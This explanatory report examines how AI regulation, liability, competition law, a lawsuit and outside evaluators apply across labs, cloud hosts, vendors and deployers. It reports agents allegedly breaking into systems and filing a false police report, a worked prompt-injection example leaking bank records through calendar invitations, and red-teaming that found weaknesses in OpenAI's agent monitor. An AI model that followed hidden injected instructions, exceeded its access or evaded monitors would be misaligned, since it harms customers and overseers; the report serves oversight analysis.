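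| A company adds half as much training again to an open-weight model | The company becomes a model maker | Possibly nobody has duties |
| A hospital puts its own brand on a high-risk product | The hospital takes on the provider's duties | No new duties |
| A cloud provider relabels a lab's model | Unclear | The lab has duties, and the cloud provider probably doesn't |

*More on SB 53*, published in the newsletter Out of Control while California was still debating the bill, points out that a developer must report on substantially modified models but might not know about modifications made by others. It also argues that a company with over $500 million in revenue can stay outside the law by licensing a model and customising it. It predicts that this will become common and that California will then try to regulate those companies too.

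A reader disagreed, because SB 53 counts the original training as well as later fine-tuning when it measures a model's computing. On that view, a vendor that added 10^22 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would be a frontier developer. The newsletter has the stronger argument, because the law defines a developer by how much computing "the person has used", and the vendor used only 10^22 operations.

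That reading creates the gap in the third row. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another company adds 4 × 10^25. The finished model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the state threshold of 10^26, so it is a frontier model, but it has no frontier developer because neither company used that many operations itself. In the EU, the second company becomes a model maker because it added half of the original amount, which is more than a third.

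The law is unclear on the case in the last row because the EU's rebranding rule covers high-risk systems, not models. A company that commissions a model and sells it under its own name counts as the maker, but the Act doesn't clearly cover one that relabels an existing model. The original lab remains responsible either way. The bigger risk is that customers and regulators don't realise the two products share a model, and therefore its faults.

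### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

The laws above mostly require precautions. Liability law decides who pays after something goes wrong, and it can reach all four companies.

Suppose the hospital also uses the vendor's agent to order medicines, and the agent orders €1 million of a drug that the hospital doesn't need. Is the hospital bound by the order? If a human buyer had placed it, that would depend on whether the hospital had authorised the buyer or made it look as though it had. But software isn't a legal person and can't hold authority in that sense. Courts tend to treat it as a tool of whoever uses it, which would bind the hospital.

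In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about wrong information, and it doesn't settle when an AI agent can sign a contract.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal enforced automated currency trades made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody chooses a language model's individual decisions in advance.

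Franzen reports that Anthropic told investors it is still unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it. The company also warned that contractual limits on its liability might not hold, and that people may be unable to review agents' work quickly enough. These uncertainties are real, although companies list even remote risks in such filings.

Suppose the hospital must pay. Its contract with the vendor limits the vendor's liability to €200,000, and the vendor's contract with the lab limits the lab's liability to €50,000.

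| Company | Share of the €1 million loss |
|---|---|
| Hospital | €800,000 |
| Vendor | €150,000 |
| Lab | €50,000 |

These numbers are invented, for a case in which both suppliers are at fault. The lab pays 5% even if a flaw in its model caused the order. Under contracts like these, the hospital has the strongest reason to require a person to approve large orders, and the lab has little financial reason to fix the flaw.

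A contract between companies can't limit what they owe an injured patient. EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable along with the maker of the finished product. The patient could claim the full amount from either the vendor or the lab. She has to show that the product was defective and caused her injury, although a court can presume either one if the technology makes proof too difficult.

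Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

Liability gives the lab a reason to fix faults that hurt identifiable people. It gives a much weaker reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Anthropic warned that a severe enough incident could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

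### Competition law as an indirect lever

Competition regulators can change who hosts, sells and adapts models, even though safety isn't their job.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It found that the cloud providers received equity and revenue-sharing rights, that some gained consultation, control or exclusivity rights, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing and engineers, raise the cost of switching cloud provider, and give the cloud providers sensitive information that rivals lacked.

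The report required no changes. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, supported publishing the facts but dissented from the section on possible harms. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API, the best-known restriction, ended in April 2026, probably more because OpenAI wanted extra computing power and customers than because of the report.

The FTC also enforces consumer protection law. Franzen reports that in October 2026 it demanded information from Anthropic about privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The demand shows that the agency can examine a lab's safety practices without a special AI statute, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic has broken the law.

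In a separate case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first wanted to force Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, partly because of the risk of unintended consequences. The sale would have removed one tie between a cloud provider and a lab, but also one of the lab's sources of money.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months considering whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger that it could investigate. It decided in March 2025 that it wasn't, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI hadn't become control. In July 2025, after an inquiry into cloud services, the CMA concluded that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK cloud spending and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. It recommended considering both companies for a special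 status that would let it impose rules on how they behave.

The EU opened similar investigations in November 2025 into whether AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish in about a year. From 12 January 2027, a separate law, the Data Act, bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch. The ban should make it cheaper for the Spanish hospital's vendor to move patient data to another provider.

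#### More competition can mean more companies to oversee

The effect on safety depends on what the regulator changes. Easier switching helps customers leave a provider with poor safeguards, which gives outsiders more leverage, and it doesn't give anyone else a copy of a model's weights.

A rule that forced labs to license their models to any qualified host would be riskier. If each host has a 2% yearly risk of theft, as assumed earlier, going from three hosts to ten would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft from about 6% to 18%. Each new host would also need to monitor for misuse, and an attacker could spread requests across more companies. Regulators could reduce these risks by requiring every host to meet the same security standard and report misuse to the lab, but someone would still have to inspect ten companies.

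Forcing software vendors to let in outside agents has a similar trade-off. It would weaken the hold that companies such as SAP have over their customers' data and let customers choose the safest agent, but it would also give more companies' agents access to the same records. A competition authority might not consider the wider access unless a safety regulator raised it.

### The suit against five model developers

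On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names the fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as plaintiffs. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five defendants from developing or deploying new models.

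The complaint opens with the July attack on Hugging Face, which it says OpenAI discovered only days later. It then alleges that agents broke into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The groups also rely on the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so the groups don't need a special AI law or the attorney general's help. But private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property because of the practice, which could be difficult for advocacy groups. They also have to persuade a state judge to halt work that Congress has so far chosen not to regulate. A complete freeze seems unlikely, though the companies could be forced to disclose internal safety records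 if the case gets far enough.

The groups sued companies that train models, not companies that host, resell or use them. Amazon and Microsoft aren't defendants, although both make their own models. If the groups won everything they asked for, Copilot could keep running on existing versions of Claude and GPT, and Microsoft could keep training its own models to replace them.

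## How auditors and safety researchers get in

The advocacy groups' lawsuit might eventually force the labs to disclose safety records. For now, outsiders can usually test a frontier model before its release only if the lab agrees, and the lab sets most of the terms.

### Tests before a release

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and published summaries in June and September 2026. Anthropic also names two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among its outside testers, and OpenAI works with both. Neither body depends on the labs for income, but the labs describe the work as cooperation, so both bodies apparently still need a lab's consent to see an unreleased model.

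OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work:

- **Independent tests.** An outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model. For GPT-5, teams tested its ability to deceive, to hack, to plan laboratory work and to work alone for long periods. Some teams received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.
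- **Reviews of method.** Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with it. Few organisations outside the big labs could repeat that experiment, so outsiders checked the method instead, and OpenAI changed it after their comments.
- **Expert probing.** Specialists in biology tried their own scenarios on a version that refuses nothing, and scored how much it would help a novice.

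OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Under its contracts, testers need written approval before they publish, and anything they learn from an unreleased model is confidential. If OpenAI shelved a model because the tests went badly, the testers couldn't tell the public why without permission. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for accuracy and confidentiality, and it has approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5.

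Tests just before release also come late. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that these tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model.

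### Testing a model and testing a system

A model test gives the model questions or tasks and scores what it does. A system test covers everything a customer uses, including the instructions, tools, permissions, filters, monitoring, and the people who respond to alarms.

Suppose the British bank's agent needs an employee's approval to email anyone outside the bank. In a model test, the model obeys 3% of the instructions hidden in emails it reads. A system tester then notices that the agent can also send calendar invitations to outsiders, which the approval rule doesn't cover. An attacker could have the agent paste customer records into an invitation.

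| 1,000 emails with a hidden instruction | Agent obeys | Employee stops | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the records by email | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Send the records in a calendar invitation | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The numbers are invented. The model scores the same in both rows, so no test of the model alone would reveal the difference. The vendor can fix the fault in an afternoon without telling the lab.

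Labs have also had system faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure that Anthropic disclosed partly so that other developers would check for similar ones. An evaluator who tested the same model with its filters on would have missed the failure.

Monitoring systems can fail as well. In a project that METR published in October 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to catch its own agents misbehaving, and found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March and also found weaknesses.

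The system also includes what a company does about the misuse it detects. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Many of the breaches may be commercial and harmless to the public, such as reselling access, but only someone who could see how Anthropic handles those accounts would know.

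### Liability and security

Testing models for dangerous abilities can cause damage. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found records suggesting that models under test might have reached the internet, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Some of these evaluations involved an outside partner, Irregular. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its public products.

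If a test damages another company's computers, that company might sue the evaluator. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with evaluators expose Anthropic to uncapped liability for specified third-party claims. Such terms probably make it easier for small organisations to accept risky work. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and a single large claim could exceed that. Anthropic can better afford the risk, but it now has a financial reason to use fewer evaluators and restrict what they try.

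Evaluators can also be hacked. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key in March 2026 that METR used to run public models, and spent a lot of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses. A lab can reduce this risk by having evaluators work in its offices on its equipment, but the lab then controls the tools they use to examine it.

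### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to a lab's employees. In early October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had earlier asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during that investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

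The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had the email access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. They say Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable, that board members and executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

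Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Their claim that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way matters either way. If it is true, an employee who spoke to METR in good faith could have broken a rule without knowing what was allowed, and colleagues who saw the dismissals would probably say less to the next evaluator. California's protection for employees who report serious dangers may not cover ordinary technical conversations with evaluators.

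### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Within a week more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked that evaluators get the same access as a lab's own senior risk staff, private conversations with employees, control over what they publish, protection from retaliation, and direct contact with the lab's board.

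The agreements so far meet some of these conditions.

| Evaluator and lab | Size | What it examines | A limit on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately |
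| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, METR's team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. The terms were tighter for a recent earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only the internal version of one report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it redacted nothing.

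The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR, which had worked inside the lab, publicly disagreed with Anthropic by saying that those models might already have crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning.

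Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it was open to interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently. METR could at least list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

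#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

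Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI approves the staff who take part, chooses the models they see and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can raise disputes directly with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the unredacted findings.

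Apollo Research can freely hold substantive talks only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI first if anyone else approaches its team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

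The dismissed researchers had feared that their firing would become an excuse for giving auditors narrower access. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise, but that doesn't show the firing was the cause, since OpenAI's lawyers would have had reasons to limit a first trial anyway. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for starting voluntarily.

#### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

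METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence against the claim that METR can't be critical. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can report a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the filters.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture also helps businesses deploy Claude, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they examine, and Accenture's role seems to conflict with that. Consultancies know how customers use models, and METR mostly doesn't, so an outright ban on such ties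 would exclude some useful expertise.

### Opening the rest of the chain

All these evaluators work at labs. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter lets labs withhold customers' sensitive data from them. This is reasonable, but it means that someone embedded at Anthropic may learn little about the British bank's agent. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic couldn't supply the records because AWS keeps them.

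#### Cloud providers

A cloud provider could let an auditor test its monitoring without showing them any customer's text. Suppose an auditor opened 40 fake accounts on Bedrock and divided a simulated attack among them. If AWS caught the accounts that sent many suspicious requests but missed the attack as a whole, the auditor would have good evidence that AWS doesn't compare traffic across accounts well enough. Running the same test on Google Cloud and on Anthropic's own service would let customers compare the three.

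Cloud providers can also test the models they sell. When Microsoft added the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it said it had put the model through safety evaluations and security reviews, but that statement didn't include the results. Amazon and Microsoft have both published frontier safety policies, according to METR's list, but such policies mainly cover how a developer handles severe risks from its own models. If a cloud provider ran the same tests on every model it sold and published the results, poor models would be harder to sell. But this would also annoy its suppliers, and customers might reasonably doubt the scores it gave its own models.

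Microsoft may be the most promising place to start. The AI Evaluator Forum has welcomed calls for embedded evaluators from Microsoft's chief executive and others. An evaluator working there could follow a request through Copilot's instructions, permissions and choice of model, and through Microsoft's own models. Google could offer similar access for Gemini in Gmail. Google DeepMind, like Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, has already taken part in a METR study of risks inside labs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

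#### Software vendors

Vendors may already have a right to audit labs. European and British data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits and to impose the same duty on its subprocessors. When Claude answers a Copilot request, Anthropic is Microsoft's subprocessor, so the duty Microsoft owes to a customer such as a bank also applies to Anthropic. These audits cover the handling of personal data, not whether Claude deceives people.

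A vendor could ask for more when it renews its contract, such as prompt notice of safety incidents, unredacted copies of the parts of outside evaluations that concern its product, and a test period before a new model goes live. Microsoft could probably get such terms because it can send requests to another lab's models instead, but a start-up that depends on one lab's coding model probably couldn't.

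#### Deployers

Deployers see what goes wrong in real use, but each sees only a small share of it. Suppose an agent makes a particular serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, and a bank gives it 2,000 tasks a month. The bank would expect to see the mistake about once every five months and might treat it as a one-off. If fifty such banks pooled their records, they would expect to find ten cases a month, enough to notice a pattern and send the lab examples.

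The bank's lawyers might worry that a shared record of mistakes would help someone sue. Airlines and hospitals have faced the same problem, and one common solution is for a neutral body to collect the reports and remove the names. Evaluators could run such a scheme for AI agents without any lab's permission.

### Buyers and insurers

Large customers have already changed a lab's rules on storing data, so they could presumably also press for better testing. Dina reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $1.7 billion each on average. A lab would be reluctant to refuse a test report to a customer that large.

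A bank's security questionnaire usually asks a supplier about encryption and staff vetting. For an AI product it could also ask:

- Which outside organisation tested this version of the model, and could the lab block its report?
- Which safeguards were on during the tests, and are the same ones on in the product we are buying?
- Who reads the alarms, and how quickly do they act?
- What happens to our agents if the vendor switches to another model?

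The second question would be a good way to find faults like Anthropic's missing filters if suppliers checked before answering. They often don't check carefully, and a thousand customers sending slightly different forms mostly creates paperwork. One questionnaire for a whole industry, with an auditor verifying a sample of the answers, would cost less and make bluffing harder.

Governments buy on a larger scale and could require independent testing in their contracts. But the Pentagon used its purchasing power to demand fewer limits on Claude, so public procurement can strengthen or weaken safeguards, depending on what the buyer wants.

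Insurers could reach the many small deployers that regulators and evaluators don't have time to visit. Suppose the bank's agent has a 3% yearly chance of causing a £5 million loss, and requiring an employee's approval cuts that chance to 1%. The expected loss falls from £150,000 to £50,000 a year. An insurer that could verify the approval step could offer a discount of up to £100,000, and even a bank that had never calculated the risk would see the benefit in its premium. A co-founder of one specialist insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, presumably because insurers need someone to verify such safeguards.

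This works only if insurers are willing to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An exclusion leaves the bank to bear the whole loss, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but the insurer then no longer has a reason to check the bank's AI.

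Insurance has the same weakness against catastrophes as liability does. According to Dina, Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover one. If an insurer caps its payout at $500 million and a disaster causes $100 billion of damage, the premium reflects only 0.5% of the harm. Insurers also base prices on past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They could still refuse to insure a lab that wouldn't let evaluators in, but Anthropic has enough cash that it could probably manage without insurance.

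### Proposals for independent audits

Several groups want to turn these arrangements into regular audits. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his colleagues proposed one scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The scheme has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

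Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators start from a developer's claims and try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI tests four such claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that the models haven't tried to do so in internal use.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has helped to lead METR's research on risks inside labs, doubts that anyone is ready for such audits. She points out that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could check, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor who approved a lab under those conditions would mostly be lending it credibility. This is a strong objection to pass-or-fail certificates, but a weaker one to checking simple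 facts, such as whether the filters are on.

Each audit also covers a single company, but many customers get their models through several. Suppose an auditor confirms that Anthropic's monitoring catches 90% of serious misuse. That figure applies only to traffic Anthropic monitors. It may be quite wrong for Bedrock, where AWS runs the detection, and the audit doesn't cover Copilot's permissions. A buyer who saw "independently audited" might not realise this.

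Auditing every combination of model, purchasing method and product isn't practical. With 6 models, 5 ways of buying them and 40 products, there would be 1,200 combinations, and each new model would add 200 more. Auditing each part once would take 51 audits. Accountants already work this way when a business outsources its payroll. The payroll company's auditor writes a report on the company's controls, and its customers' auditors all rely on that report.

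For AI, the lab's auditor would report on the model and the security of its weights. The cloud provider's auditor would cover filters, monitoring and hosted copies, and the vendor's would cover instructions and permissions. Each auditor would have to name the model version and the safeguards in use, so that the next auditor could tell whether the report still applied.

Separate audits would still miss faults that appear only when the parts work together, like the sepsis cases that teams of agents missed and single agents caught. Somebody would also have to test the finished product, at least for uses such as hospitals and payments, where mistakes can do serious harm. The vendor is best placed to arrange this, since it chooses the model and usually knows when the model changes. In Copilot's automatic mode, the model can change from one request to the next, so Microsoft would have to test its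 product with every model available in that mode.
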